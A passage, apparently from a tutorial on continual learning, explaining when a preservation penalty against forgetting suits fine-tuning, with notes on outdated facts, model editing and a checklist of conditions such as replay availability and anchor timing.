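Outdated facts resemble the swapped operators. If a country elects a new president, a penalty on questions about its president pulls the model back towards the old name. The trainer can leave such questions out of the penalty and keep it for others. Schumann and colleagues also mention model editing, in which a second model learns to change the first model's weights to correct individual false or outdated answers.

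A preservation term is a reasonable choice under the following conditions:

- The old performance already meets its requirement. If the remaining errors matter, the trainer also needs a source of correct answers.
- The trainer cannot keep old examples. If they can, replay deserves a test first, perhaps with the old model's outputs as targets.
- The anchor dates from before any loss of performance.
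- The inputs or importance estimates cover the behaviour worth keeping and leave out the behaviour that has to change.
- The new task does not require the model to reverse many protected answers. Pretrained features help, because the model can then learn more with smaller changes.
- If nobody will name the task at test time, the training method has some other way to keep new classes from displacing old ones.
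- The trainer can afford to test several strengths, and checks new learning and individual lost answers as well as average accuracy on the old task.
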